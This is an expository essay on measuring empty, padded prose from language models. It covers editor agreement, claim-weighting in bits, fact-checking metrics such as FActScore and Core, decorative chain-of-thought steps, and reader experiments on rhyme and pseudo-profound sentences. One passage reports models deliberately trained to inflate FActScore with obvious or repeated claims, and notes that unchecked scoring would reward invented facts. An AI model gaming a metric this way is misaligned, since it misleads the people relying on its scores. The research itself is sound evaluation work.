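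On whether a text was slop overall, the three pairs of editors had AC1 values of 0.07, 0.21 and 0.16, and kappas close to zero. The results for individual pairs suggest that people can't reliably agree on density either. Two editors had an AC1 of 0.94 for density, but the code appeared in only 7% of the texts they both coded, so they mostly agreed that it was absent. The third editor used the code far more often, and had AC1 values of 0.23 and 0.30 with the other two. The average kappa for density was 0.17.

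When the researchers pooled both kinds of text, all seven codes predicted the overall verdict. Relevance was the strongest predictor, followed by density and tone. Density mattered less in the search answers, perhaps because they averaged 55 words and had little room for padding. As with the straw-man results, these links may be stronger because the same people made both judgments.

The finding about relevance is a problem for every measure in this section, because none of them compares the text with the reader's question. For example, all three editors marked one passage as irrelevant even though it describes in plenty of concrete detail how Roman physicians treated injured gladiators.

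The team then tried to predict the verdicts automatically. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a random slop text above a random acceptable one, where guessing gives 0.5. The best methods used only grammatical features, such as sentence depth and the mix of parts of speech, and reached 0.64 and 0.68. Adding word statistics and the standard measures of density and repetition didn't help, although the standard measures did best on news alone.

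Language models did no better. With the editors' full guide in the prompt, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini called between 3% and 8% of texts slop, while the editors averaged about 35%. The models' kappas with the editors were between −0.01 and 0.03. The editors agreed with each other about as poorly, so no model could have scored very highly against these labels.

Changing the prompt could make GPT-5 look far too lenient or far too strict. When the researchers gave it one code at a time, it found a density problem in every news article, while the editors found one in 32% of them.

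### Using the measures for screening

These measures can still save an editor time if the editor scores texts of the same genre and similar length, then reads those at both extremes. Two scores together can be more useful than one. For example, "Robust, scalable and transformative" has a high idea density and a specificity of zero. A search for that combination would find many similar sentences, along with some good general statements.

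The measures can also be used to track a model over time. If its answers to a fixed set of prompts lose half their names and numbers after an update, the new answers may be vaguer, or the old ones may have been full of irrelevant or invented detail. To find out which, a developer has to split the answers into claims and check what the reader learns from each one.

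## Counting and weighing claims

You can measure how much information a text gives its reader by listing its claims and giving more weight to those the reader thought less likely beforehand. This is slower than the word-level measures, but it can distinguish a new fact from an unusual phrase. Most of the steps come from fact-checking, where researchers split language models' answers into claims and check them one at a time. The weighting comes from a theory of information that two philosophers published in 1952.

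### A worked paragraph

One claim entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. The procedure has six steps:

1. Split the text into claims.
2. Rewrite each claim so that a reader can understand it without the surrounding text.
3. Merge claims that entail each other, and drop any claim that another one entails.
4. Check which claims are true, and give false ones no credit.
5. Weigh each remaining claim by its informativeness to a specified reader.
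6. Add up the weights and divide by the number of words in the original text.

The weight in step 5 is

informativeness = −log₂(probability the reader gave the claim beforehand)

A claim the reader was 99% sure of carries 0.01 bits, and one the reader thought 25% likely carries 2 bits. Each halving of the probability adds one bit. Surprisal is also measured in bits, but it uses a language model's probability for a word, while informativeness uses a reader's probability for a claim.

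Suppose the reader is a councillor who has read the minutes of the last meeting. The minutes mention that residents had asked for Sunday opening, but not how the Sunday trial went. The councillor then receives this invented report of 58 words:

> The Sunday trial was not a whim, it was a response to requests from residents. On an average Sunday, 37 people came, and most of them had never used the library before. The atmosphere was warm, welcoming and inviting. There are good arguments on both sides, and the right decision will ultimately depend on the library's own circumstances.

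| Claim, made self-contained | Reader's probability | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| The library's Sunday trial was not a whim | 1, given the next claim | 0 |
| The Sunday trial was a response to requests from residents | 0.95 | 0.07 |
| On an average Sunday of the trial, 37 people came to the library | 1/32 | 5 |
| Most of the trial's Sunday visitors had never used the library before | 0.25 | 2 |
| The atmosphere during the Sunday trial was warm | 0.9 | 0.15 |
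| The atmosphere during the Sunday trial was welcoming | 0.97, given that it was warm | 0.04 |
| The atmosphere during the Sunday trial was inviting | 1, given that it was welcoming | 0 |
| There are good arguments for and against Sunday opening | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| The right decision on Sunday opening depends on the library's circumstances | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The attendance figure gets 5 bits because the councillor would have thought any whole number from 10 to 41 equally likely, which makes 32 possibilities. The whole paragraph carries 7.3 bits, or about 0.13 bits per word. Its second sentence carries 7 of the 7.3 bits in 17 words. The other 41 words, which contain the false contrast, the tricolon and the hedged synthesis, carry the remaining 0.3.

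If the attendance sheets show that only 27 people came on an average Sunday, the claim about 37 loses its 5 bits, leaving the paragraph with 2.3 bits, or 0.04 per word. A councillor who had worked at the desk throughout the trial would already know about the attendance and the visitors, and would learn almost nothing from the paragraph.

Step 6 divides by the total number of words in the text because many empty sentences produce no claims. If you divided by the number of claims instead, a writer could add such sentences without lowering the score.

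### Restatements and rejected alternatives

Carnap and Bar-Hillel (1952), in *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information*, defined this measure for small artificial languages in which they could list every possible state of the world. They used a census of three people, each male or female and young or old, which has 64 possible results. "The first person is male" is true in 32 of them. If all 64 are equally likely, the sentence has a probability of one half and carries 1 bit. "The first person is a young man and the second a young woman" is true in four, so it carries 4 bits.

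They also considered a simpler measure, 1 minus the probability. In a series of unrelated facts, each with a probability of one half, the first fact adds 1/2 to this measure, the second 1/4 and the third 1/8, even though the later facts are just as new to the reader. With the logarithm, each fact adds 1 bit.

Overlapping claims need the chain rule:

bits(A and B) = bits(A) + bits(B, given A)

If A entails B, a reader who has accepted A gives B a probability of 1. B then adds −log₂ 1 = 0 bits, so "inviting" gets no credit after "welcoming". When two claims only partly overlap, as with "warm" followed by "welcoming", the second gets partial credit.

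For a contrast of the form "not X but Y", where Y rules out X, the chain rule gives

bits(not X and Y) = bits(Y) + bits(not X, given Y) = bits(Y) + 0

A response to residents' requests isn't a whim, so the councillor learns nothing more from "not a whim". Even as the first claim in the report, it would have carried only 0.01 bits if the councillor had given "whim" a probability of 1%.

Correcting a real mistake conveys far more information. Suppose a councillor thinks there is a 90% chance that the main cost of Sunday opening is heating, a 5% chance that it is staff, and a 5% chance that it is something else. "The main cost is not heating" then carries 3.3 bits. Once heating is ruled out, staff and "something else" are equally likely, so "it is staff" adds 1 bit, for a total of 4.3. "The main cost is staff" would carry all 4.3 bits by itself, because there can be only one main cost.

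Rejecting X adds information beyond Y when the reader believed X and doesn't take Y to exclude it. Someone who thinks stress causes ulcers may learn that bacteria cause them and conclude that both do. If that reader now gives a 40% chance that stress is not a cause, "not from stress" adds 1.3 bits. An editor therefore needs to estimate how likely the reader is to still believe X after reading Y.

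Claims can also carry more information together than the sum of what each carries alone. In one of Carnap and Bar-Hillel's examples, a thing could have any of 64 combinations of properties. One sentence narrows these to 32, and another narrows the original 64 to a different 32, so each carries 1 bit alone. Because the two sets share only one combination, the sentences together carry 6 bits. Adding up stand-alone weights would therefore overcount restatements and undercount claims that are more informative together.

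### Whose probabilities to use

Carnap and Bar-Hillel's measure suits an "ideal" receiver with a perfect memory, who knows all of logic and mathematics and sees every consequence at once. To measure an actual text, we need the probabilities its readers assign to its claims.

The most direct way to get these probabilities is to ask some readers before they read the text. The questions should include false versions of the claims, such as "most of the Sunday visitors were regular users", so that readers can't guess the right answers from the list. If readers disagree, averaging the bits each learns is better than averaging their probabilities. Suppose one reader gives a claim 99% and another gives it 1%. The average probability is 50%, which is worth 1 bit, but the readers learn 0.01 and 6.6 bits, an average of 3.3.

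A program can make a rougher estimate. *CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used a model that estimates how likely one sentence is if another is true. For biographies, the second sentence was a truism such as "this person exists" or "this person breathes". The claim's weight was calculated for each truism, and the lowest was kept. The result is the claim's weight for a reader who knows almost nothing about the person. For the councillor, you could replace the truisms with sentences from the minutes. But the method uses one sentence at a time, so it would miss anything that follows only from two of them together.

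Errors in these estimates matter most for unlikely claims. Changing a probability from 0.99 to 0.95 adds only 0.06 bits, while changing it from 0.01 to 0.001 adds 3.3. Few readers can tell a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance, so it makes sense to cap each claim's weight at, say, 7 bits.

When a claim is vague, the reader may not know which meaning to assign a probability to. "The trial was transformative" is nearly certain if any improvement counts, so it carries almost no information, but it might carry 5 bits if it means that membership doubled. A cautious scorer would use the weakest reading that fits the words, because the writer hasn't committed to anything stronger.

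Claimify, the claim splitter in Metropolitansky and Larson's *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), is stricter. It uses a language model to check whether a group of readers would probably agree on what a sentence means, and discards the sentence if not. One example sentence reports that John spoke about the backing executives had given him, and ends with the "-ing" clause "highlighting the importance of mentorship". Readers can't tell whether John talked about mentorship or the writer added that interpretation.

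Some claims are surprising because they are false. Carnap and Bar-Hillel's measure assigns high information to a false sentence that says a lot, and infinite information to a contradiction. They accepted this, writing that a contradiction "is too informative to be true". The philosopher Luciano Floridi later proposed that only true content should count as information. I think Floridi's rule is safer for scoring text, because if a developer rewarded bits without checking the claims, a model could score highly by inventing unlikely facts.

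A strict truth check can undervalue near misses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005) describes a caterer preparing for an event that 200 people will attend. "There will be 201 people" is false and "there will be between 100 and 200" is true, but the false figure is more useful to the caterer. One solution is to replace a slightly wrong number with a range that includes the true one. If the true average at the library was 36, the claim of 37 could count as "between 35 and 39", which covers five of the councillor's 32 possibilities and so carries 2.7 bits instead of the exact figure's 5.

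Claims that nobody can check should go in a separate total. Otherwise the scorer has to treat them all as true or all as false.

Bits also don't measure relevance, which was the best predictor of the copy-editors' overall verdicts on "slop". Someone who asks how many planets there are may already think "eight" quite likely, so the right answer carries only about one bit. An obscure fact about one of Neptune's moons might carry ten, though it wouldn't answer the question.

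*All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this matters for fact-checking scores. The researchers took models' answers to 6,733 questions and had a model remove or falsify the most important piece of information in each. Falsifying it lowered the share of true claims by only about 5 to 7%, and removing it hardly changed the share. Answers to questions with a single correct answer contained about 22 claims on average, so one error made little difference. The researchers' own scores use only the claims a model has labelled vital to the question. The same filter can be applied before step 5 of the procedure.

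### How splitting changes the score

*FActScore* (2023) made claim splitting a standard way to check long answers from language models. A model splits each sentence into short statements, and another step checks each one against a source such as Wikipedia. The score is

FActScore = claims the source supports / all claims

It measures only precision, so a model can raise its score by making fewer claims. *OpenFActScore* (2025) points out that the method also treats every claim as equally important. A model can therefore easily score well with empty text.

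Jiang and colleagues demonstrated this by training two models to write bad biographies. One set was full of obvious statements, and the other kept repeating the safest facts. The researchers then scored both sets with and without Core, their method for choosing which claims to count. Mistral is an open model with 7 billion parameters, and GPT-2 is a much weaker model from 2019.

| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
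|---|---|---|
| Mistral, normal | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, obvious statements | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repetition | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, obvious statements | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repetition | 35.4% | 5.4% |

GPT-2 scored 28 points higher when stating the obvious than Mistral did when writing normally. GPT-2 gained much less from repetition, probably because it has to produce at least one correct fact about a person before it can repeat it.

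Core selects the set of claims with the greatest total weight in which no claim entails another. From "Michael Collins was a pilot", "Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot" and "Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11", it keeps the last, which entails the others. It also penalises a writer who covers every outcome. If someone says that a coin landed heads, landed tails, and landed both heads and tails, counting the two single outcomes separately would give half marks. Core keeps only the combined claim, which is false, and gives no marks. Core uses the weights only to choose claims and then counts the chosen claims equally, so a 5-bit claim counts the same as a 0.5-bit claim.

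Without merging, the result depends heavily on how finely the program splits the text. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) applied several splitting methods to the same biographies of 500 people, written by 12 models. The original sentences supported 42.3 claims per biography from one method and 20.0 from another. The biographies' FActScores also changed with the method.

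Metropolitansky and Larson found an even larger gap when they compared Claimify with three existing methods, VeriScore, SAFE and DnD, on 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot. The fourth column in the table is the share of checkable details that the claims covered. The last column covers sentences that make no factual claim and gives the share from which the method correctly extracted nothing.

| Method | Claims | Entailed by the text | Details covered | Claimless sentences left alone |
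|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% | 97.9% |
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.3% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% | 6.5% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% | 2.7% |

The last column matters most for finding empty forms. Human annotators judged that more than a third of the sentences contained no factual claim, but DnD extracted claims from nearly all of these. Neither DnD nor SAFE includes instructions for such sentences, and a model that is required to return claims will usually return some. A developer who used either method would therefore count claims in a closing sentence that has none. VeriScore seldom extracts claims from such sentences, but it misses nearly half of the checkable details. Claimify best balances avoiding false extractions with capturing details, though its own developers designed the test.

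Claim extraction can work less well on some subjects. According to *MedScore* (2025), 81.3% of the claims that FActScore's splitter extracted from medical answers were invalid. VeriScore made few errors on the same answers but left out many informative facts.

It isn't clear how far to split a claim. Metropolitansky and Larson use the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban". It divides into one claim about each state, but you could go on to "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists". Each further split raises the number of claims, but the total number of bits stays the same if you add them with the chain rule. Suppose the reader gives California's ban a probability of 0.25 and, once they know about it, gives New York's ban 0.4. The two claims carry 2 and 1.3 bits, which add up to the 3.3 bits of the joint claim, whose probability is 0.1. Splitting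 off "California exists" adds no bits because the reader already knows it.

Some evidence suggests that merging has this effect in practice. *DnDScore* (2024) ran the output of several splitting methods through Core, after which each method's average was between 19 and 25 claims per text. Core removed the most claims when a program had made each claim self-contained, because that step repeats the same background across claims.

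How a text is split still affects whether its claims are judged true, because a small claim can lose the context that makes it true or false. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a podcast about electric cars on which John Smith supports government regulation. The claim "John Smith supports government regulations" seems complete, but a fact-checker might find that he opposes them in health care and mark it false. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) concludes that neither very fine nor very coarse splitting is ideal.

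Large claims have the opposite problem, since one wrong detail can cancel the credit for the correct ones. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example of a sentence that puts France's population at 64.5 million in 2026, excluding overseas departments. VeriScore treats this as one claim, so a wrong year makes the whole claim false. TriQua stores the population as a core statement and the year and the exclusion as separate qualifiers. If only the year is wrong, the sentence scores two out of three. TriQua still uses all three parts together when it looks for evidence.

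TriQua also counts repeated units only once. From a sentence about the footballer Ronaldo winning two trophies with Corinthians, it may extract two facts that both mention his playing for the club. That makes four units, but only three are distinct because his playing for the club is counted twice. Removing such repeats brought the scores closer to human ones.

On 157 biographies by ChatGPT, TriQua's scores correlated with human accuracy scores at 0.89 to 0.91, depending on which language model ran it. VeriScore's correlations were 0.88 to 0.89, and RefChecker's, which are based on simple three-part statements, were 0.86 to 0.90. So although the choice of splitter greatly affects the number of claims, it seems to matter much less for ranking biographies by accuracy. Nobody in the study rated informativeness, so these correlations are not evidence about it.

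### When reasoning adds no bits

A valid deduction gives an ideal reader no new information, because the premises already entail the conclusion. Carnap and Bar-Hillel assigned zero bits to the sentence "17 × 19 = 323", though they acknowledged that some people may learn a lot from it. Philosophers call this problem the scandal of deduction. An editor who relied only on a score in bits would therefore delete most of a mathematical proof. The definition of an empty form avoids this by counting both claims and steps of an argument as content, so the steps need their own score.

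The test is to remove one step and check whether the conclusion still follows from the rest. Here is another invented report to the parish council:

> Each Sunday costs £90 in staff time. The library would open on 50 Sundays a year, so the annual cost would be £4,500. The key insight is that libraries are about people. The council has set aside £4,000. The plan is therefore £500 over budget.

The conclusion loses its support if any one of the £90, the 50 Sundays and the £4,000 is removed, but the sentence about people can go without affecting it. The £4,500 is less clear. An ideal reader could work it out from the £90 and the 50 Sundays, so it carries no bits and the conclusion still follows without it. But an ordinary reader would then have to do the multiplication, and would find it harder to spot a mistake.

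The test therefore needs three possible results: removing a step breaks the inference, makes it harder to follow, or leaves it unchanged. Of the five steps before the conclusion, three are necessary, one is helpful and one has no effect. An editor should cut only the step that has no effect. Unlike the deletion test for a single sentence, this test shows what supports the conclusion.

Removing one step at a time can miss useful steps when an argument has two independent reasons. If the council could reject the plan because of its cost or because nobody is free to staff the desk, the conclusion still holds after removing either reason. You can catch this by also presenting each reason alone and asking whether it is enough to support the conclusion.

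Judges may also accept a conclusion because they already believed it. Changing the figures helps with this. If each Sunday costs £70 in the test version, the plan is £500 under budget, and a judge can reach that result only by using the steps.

### Idle steps in models' written reasoning

Researchers have run similar tests on chains of thought, the reasoning that language models write out before an answer. They change a step and check whether the model's answer changes too. This doesn't test whether the written argument is valid, since the model's answer may not depend on a step that a reader needs.

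Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, changed the numbers in one step slightly and made the model answer at once. They compared the probability of its original answer with and without the change:

effect of a step = probability with the step intact − probability with the step altered

They measured this effect once with the earlier steps intact, to test whether the step was necessary, and once with the earlier numbers altered too, to test whether the step could lead to the answer without them. The step's score is the average size of the two effects. Suppose altering a step lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.88 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.30 to 0.20 when they are not. The effects are 0.02 and 0.10, so the score is 0.06.

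The team called a step decorative if its score was 0.005 or less. On a set of competition mathematics problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, compared with about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. Most of these steps were intermediate calculations. Some were the "aha moments" of the title, in which a model seems to stop and check its work. In one example, the check was correct, but the model still gave a wrong answer based on the altered numbers that came before the check.

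Deleting the lowest-scoring half of the steps largely preserved the model's accuracy, while deleting high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. The team then trained a smaller Nemotron model on 300 of these shortened chains, and its accuracy on the mathematics problems stayed at 88%. The paper describes the reasoning as 66% shorter, but the average length fell from 732 to 488 tokens, a reduction of one third.

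*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) tests 16 models by deleting whole sentences from their reasoning. A sentence is necessary if the answer changes without it, and sufficient if the model gives the same answer after seeing only that sentence. When GPT-5.4 judged whether film reviews were favourable, only 0.1% of its sentences were necessary. For one review that called a film "very, very slow", it wrote five steps, any one of which was enough for the verdict "negative".

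A model may still use such steps even though they are repetitive. Kimi-K2.5 solved 96% of school mathematics problems when it wrote out its reasoning and 2% when it didn't, yet only 1.4% of its sentences were necessary. Basu and Chakraborty call this scaffolding, because the model needs the reasoning but can do without almost any single part of it. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) supports this explanation. When the researchers removed or changed an important step, the models could still recover the right answer from the others.

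The highest scores in Basu and Chakraborty's study are hard to interpret. On the film reviews, 88.3% of the sentences by OpenAI's o4-mini were necessary and 1.6% were sufficient. The researchers took this as a sign of genuine reasoning. But a review could only be favourable or unfavourable, so a model that guessed would repeat its original answer about half the time. A match rate of only 1.6% suggests that many of the altered prompts produced no usable answer. Shuffling the sentences also changed the result 91% of the time, which is strange for such a simple judgment.

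Steps seem to matter more when a problem is harder or the evidence conflicts. Basu and Chakraborty wrote some reviews with a single clear cue and others with conflicting cues, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story. With conflicting cues, the share of necessary sentences rose from 8% to 28% for DeepSeek-V3.2, from 3% to 35% for Claude Opus and from 18% to 30% for GPT-OSS-120B.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, found a similar pattern with planted errors. They took problems that Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, had solved correctly. They put a mistake into one step of each solution, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. The model then got 3.9% of the school mathematics problems wrong, 22.3% of the multiple-choice exam questions and 40.9% of a collection of harder reasoning tasks. Its normal accuracy on the three sets was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%.

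The planted errors were numerical in the mathematics problems and verbal elsewhere, which could have explained the difference, so Jia and Mu swapped them. Verbal errors led to wrong answers in only 6.5% of cases on school mathematics, while numerical errors did so in 64.5% of cases on harder arithmetic. Task difficulty mattered much more than the kind of error. But some of the wrong answers on the harder tasks may have had other causes. Human annotators reviewed a sample of these answers and judged that the model had ignored the planted mistake in 40% of them.

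A model may therefore write out reasoning for an easy problem that it hardly uses. A developer who wants cheaper answers can shorten this reasoning, but should test the shortened version on readers before presenting it as an explanation. Most of the steps that Zhao and colleagues found decorative were calculations, which someone checking a bill or a budget may need.

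## Testing whether the forms make a text seem deeper to readers

A paragraph that tells its reader almost nothing can still seem insightful. To test whether an empty form causes that impression, an experimenter has to change the form, keep the content the same and compare readers' ratings. Psychologists have done this for rhyme, reversed word order and irrelevant brain science. Readers usually rate the version with the form higher, by anywhere from almost nothing to more than a point on a nine-point scale. Most of these forms only resemble the ones language models overuse.

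### Isolating the form

To test the contrast in the report on the library's Sunday trial, you could show half of your readers, chosen at random, "The Sunday trial was not a whim, it was a response to requests from residents." The other half would see "The Sunday trial was a response to requests from residents." Both groups rate how insightful the sentence is and how likely it is to be true. Each reader sees only one version, because someone who sees both might guess what you are testing, and because ordinary readers seldom get the same answer in two versions.

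The contrast also makes the sentence five words longer, and *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites evidence that people prefer explanations that are longer or that add an empty label for the thing explained. A third group should therefore read a plain version of the same length, such as "The Sunday trial that the library ran was a response to requests from local residents."

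Researchers usually express the result as a standardised effect size:

d = (mean rating with the form − mean rating without it) / standard deviation of the ratings

As a rule of thumb, if every reader gives one rating, each group needs about 16/d² readers for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations. That is about 256 readers per group for an effect of 0.25, and 1,600 for an effect of 0.1. You can use fewer readers if each one rates many different sentences, which also makes the result depend less on any one odd sentence.

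### Rhyme and reversed word order

The cleanest minimal pairs come from proverbs. In *The Keats heuristic*, McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (1999) took 30 rhyming sayings that pilot readers didn't recognise and replaced one rhyming word in each with a synonym. "Woes unite foes" became "Woes unite enemies" or "Misfortunes unite foes". Sixty students each rated the accuracy of 30 sayings on a scale from 1 to 9. Ten of the sayings were in rhyming form, and no student saw two versions of the same one. The rhyming versions averaged 6.38, and the two altered sets averaged 5.15 and 5.33. All 60 students then said that rhyming sayings are no more accurate than others.

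That is a large gain for one word, but part of it may come from awkward wording in the altered version. "Great spenders are bad lenders" became "Great spenders are bad loaners", which sounds unnatural. The students found the altered sayings about as easy to understand as the originals, but a clear sentence can still sound wrong. Comparing both with a third version in ordinary prose ("People who spend freely seldom lend") would separate the effect of the rhyme from that of the clumsy synonym.

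In a follow-up, *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)* (2000), the same two researchers found the rhyme advantage again. It shrank when they warned readers to separate a saying's poetic qualities from its meaning.

Kara-Yakoubian, Walker and colleagues (2020), in *Beauty and truth, truth and beauty*, ran a similar test on antimetabole, the kind of chiasmus that repeats words in reverse order. One pair was "It's nice to be important, but it's more important to be nice" and "It's nice to be important, but it's more critical to be kind". They used only pairs that pilot readers judged unfamiliar and equal in meaning. The last column below gives the difference in mean accuracy rating divided by the standard deviation of the ratings.

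| Study | People | Reversed | Paraphrase | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 6.28 | 6.08 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 206 | 5.04 | 5.00 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 205 | 4.76 | 4.69 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 186 | 4.85 | 4.71 | 0.08 |

The differences were statistically significant in every study except the second, but they were tiny. Study 1 found a gain of 0.2 points on a nine-point scale, compared with more than a full point for rhyme on the same scale in the earlier experiment. After the second study found no difference, the team made the paraphrases less like the originals by rewriting a whole half of each sentence (Kara-Yakoubian, 2022, *Expressions such as "all for one, one for all" are perceived as more accurate*). For example, they paired "Little things make perfection, but perfection is no little thing" with a version that began "Small details make flawless results". With these paraphrases, the difference was significant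 again, with an effect size of d = 0.04.

Both versions of the "important" sentence use "but" to make a contrast, so the experiment can measure what the repeated words add but not what a contrast adds.

The usual explanation for both results is processing fluency, which is how easily a reader takes something in. Schwarz (2023) argues that people can judge a claim by examining its details, which takes effort, or by noticing how easy it is to process. They notice the ease more readily than its cause, so when a rhyme makes a claim easier to process, they can mistake that ease for a sign that the claim is true.

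The evidence for this mechanism is mixed. In the fourth study on reversed sentences, readers responded about 11% faster to the reversed versions, and faster responses went with higher accuracy ratings. But people may respond quickly because they already agree. In the rhyme experiment, readers' ratings of how easily they understood the sayings didn't differ between versions, though such ratings could miss a difference of a fraction of a second.

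If fluency is the cause, different empty forms should have different effects. "Warm, welcoming and inviting" is easy to read because each adjective prepares the reader for the next. A false contrast may well be slower to read than the plain claim, because the reader has to take in an alternative and then discard it. Fluency alone therefore gives little reason to expect a contrast to seem truer.

### Sentences with no claim in them

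Readers can find a sentence profound even when it has no content. In *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015) used websites that assemble random buzzwords into grammatical sentences, such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena." In their first study, 279 students rated ten of these sentences for profundity on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 2.6, between "somewhat profound" and "fairly profound". About a quarter of the students gave an average rating above 3.

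The wording of the task probably helped. The instructions said that the researchers were interested in how people experience the profound, and invited readers to think about what each statement might mean. Four of the five answers on the scale also grant the statement some profundity. Still, people did use the bottom of the scale when they had reason to. In the third study, 114 people rated a mixture of statements:

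| Kind of statement | Example | Mean profundity |
|---|---|---|
| Motivational quotations | "A wet person does not fear the rain" | 3.05 |
| Random buzzwords and vague tweets by the author Deepak Chopra | "Nature is a self-regulating ecosystem of awareness" | 2.72 |
| Mundane facts | "Newborn babies require constant attention" | 1.44 |

The vague statements scored much closer to the quotations than to the plain facts. This is good evidence that a sentence can seem deep without making a claim, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the form. A random sentence has no meaning to paraphrase, so it can't be compared with a plain version of itself. It also differs from "Newborn babies require constant attention" in vocabulary, subject and clarity, and any of these could explain the difference in scores.

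The result fits "not a mirror but a portal" fairly well, since readers also have to supply the meaning of that abstract image themselves. It is harder to apply to a hedged synthesis such as "The right decision will ultimately depend on the library's own circumstances." Readers might rate that sentence about the same as the facts about babies because it uses everyday words, but nobody in these studies rated a sentence like it.

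Pennycook's team also found that people who did better on reasoning problems rated the random sentences as less profound in all four studies, with correlations between about −0.2 and −0.35. It is less certain whether those people are better at telling the empty statements from the real quotations or just give lower ratings overall. The correlation between reasoning and the gap in ratings between the two kinds of statement was 0.23 in the third study and only 0.10 in the fourth, too small to distinguish from zero.

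### Reasons and explanations that add nothing

Some empty forms, such as "The key insight is", suggest that reasoning will follow. The most closely related experiments tested explanations that contained irrelevant information. In 2008, Weisberg and colleagues gave people descriptions of psychological findings, each with either a good explanation or a circular one that only restated the finding. Some versions also included a neuroscience detail that explained nothing.

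One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking another person's point of view. The circular explanation was that people make more mistakes when judging what others know. The irrelevant detail was that brain scans link the effect to circuits in the frontal lobe "known to be involved in self-knowledge".

The detail made circular explanations more satisfying to 81 novices and to 22 students on a neuroscience course. It didn't do so for 48 experts, who found good explanations less satisfying with the detail than without it.

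In *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024), 887 biology and biochemistry students in Göttingen each rated one version of the example above from −2 to 2. The ratings came from lectures given over many years.

| Explanation | Without neuroscience | With neuroscience |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.83 | 0.28 |
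| Circular | −0.04 | 0.07 |

Here the irrelevant detail hardly helped the circular explanation and made the good one seem worse. One example can be unrepresentative, so the team also ran a preregistered online study in which 430 people rated explanations of 18 findings. Adding neuroscience raised ratings among people with less education or training in the field, and the effect faded as expertise increased. The effect didn't clearly depend on whether the explanation was good or circular, which differs from the original result.

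The ratings depended about as much on which finding was explained as on whether the explanation was good or circular. An experiment on false contrasts that used only two or three sentences could therefore easily overestimate or underestimate their effect. In the classroom, the pattern became stable only after about 400 students.

Väth and colleagues cite an analysis that pooled 60 experiments on lay readers and found a mild but clear benefit from irrelevant neuroscience, averaging about 0.25 standard deviations. With eight outlying results removed, the average was 0.28 in experiments where each person saw material with and without the neuroscience, and 0.18 in experiments that used separate groups.

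The benefit depended even more on what the researchers measured. Among the experiments with separate groups, it was 0.28 for how satisfying or understandable the text seemed, but only 0.09 for whether readers agreed with it. Michael et al. (2013) combined the original experiment on brain pictures with ten new experiments and found that the pictures had little or no influence on whether readers agreed.

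So readers can enjoy an explanation more without believing its conclusion more firmly. This is consistent with the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, in which empty rhetoric had no measurable effect on what people chose. Someone who tests an empty form should measure both how insightful and how true readers find the text, because the first can rise without the second.

An empty reason can also change what people do. *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) reports three field experiments. In the best known, someone asked to go ahead of a person using a photocopier. Adding "because I have to make copies" worked about as well as a real reason, and better than no reason, when the favour was small, but no better than no reason when the favour was bigger.

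*Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984) partially replicated the photocopier experiment, and in its first study, with 82 people, compliance varied with the kind of reason given. People were evidently listening to some extent, although the original experiment is usually taken to show that they respond to the word "because" without listening to the rest. Both experiments are weak evidence about prose, because letting a stranger use a photocopier is a small favor and doesn't show whether the reason seemed deep.

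### Three claims and four

Tricolons have the most direct evidence of the three main forms, though the experiments varied the number of claims rather than the rhythm of the wording. Shu and Carlson (2014), in *When three charms but four alarms*, showed people messages about a politician or about products such as shampoo and breakfast cereal. According to Prus (2014), a professional brand namer, the messages contained between one and six positive claims. Three claims left a better impression than two, and a better one than four or more. Carlson's explanation, quoted in CBIA's *In Marketing Three's a Charm*, is that too many claims remind people that someone is trying to persuade them, so they discount all the claims.

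The pattern doesn't hold everywhere. *When the "Charm of Three" Fades* (2022) reproduced it only among consumers who were not picturing the product. When readers have no reason to suspect a sales pitch, more positive claims can work better. Nordmo and Selart describe a 1965 experiment in which people's liking for someone rose with each of four positive traits in the description.

These results are hard to apply to "warm, welcoming and inviting" because the library's three adjectives make roughly one claim. A shampoo with three advantages has more to recommend it than one with two, so readers may be right to think better of it. A test of the form itself would compare "warm" with "warm, welcoming and inviting", and with versions that use two and four near-synonyms. If three adjectives still made the best impression, their number would explain the effect.

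### Readers who know the form

The people in most of these experiments read isolated sentences and had no reason to distrust them. Someone who uses a chatbot every day may see the same contrast several times a day. Several results suggest that the forms would impress such a reader less. The warning about poetic qualities weakened the effect of rhyme, and experts weren't misled by irrelevant neuroscience. Readers in the study by Zamaraeva and colleagues were already more likely to suspect a machine when a passage contained "rather than".

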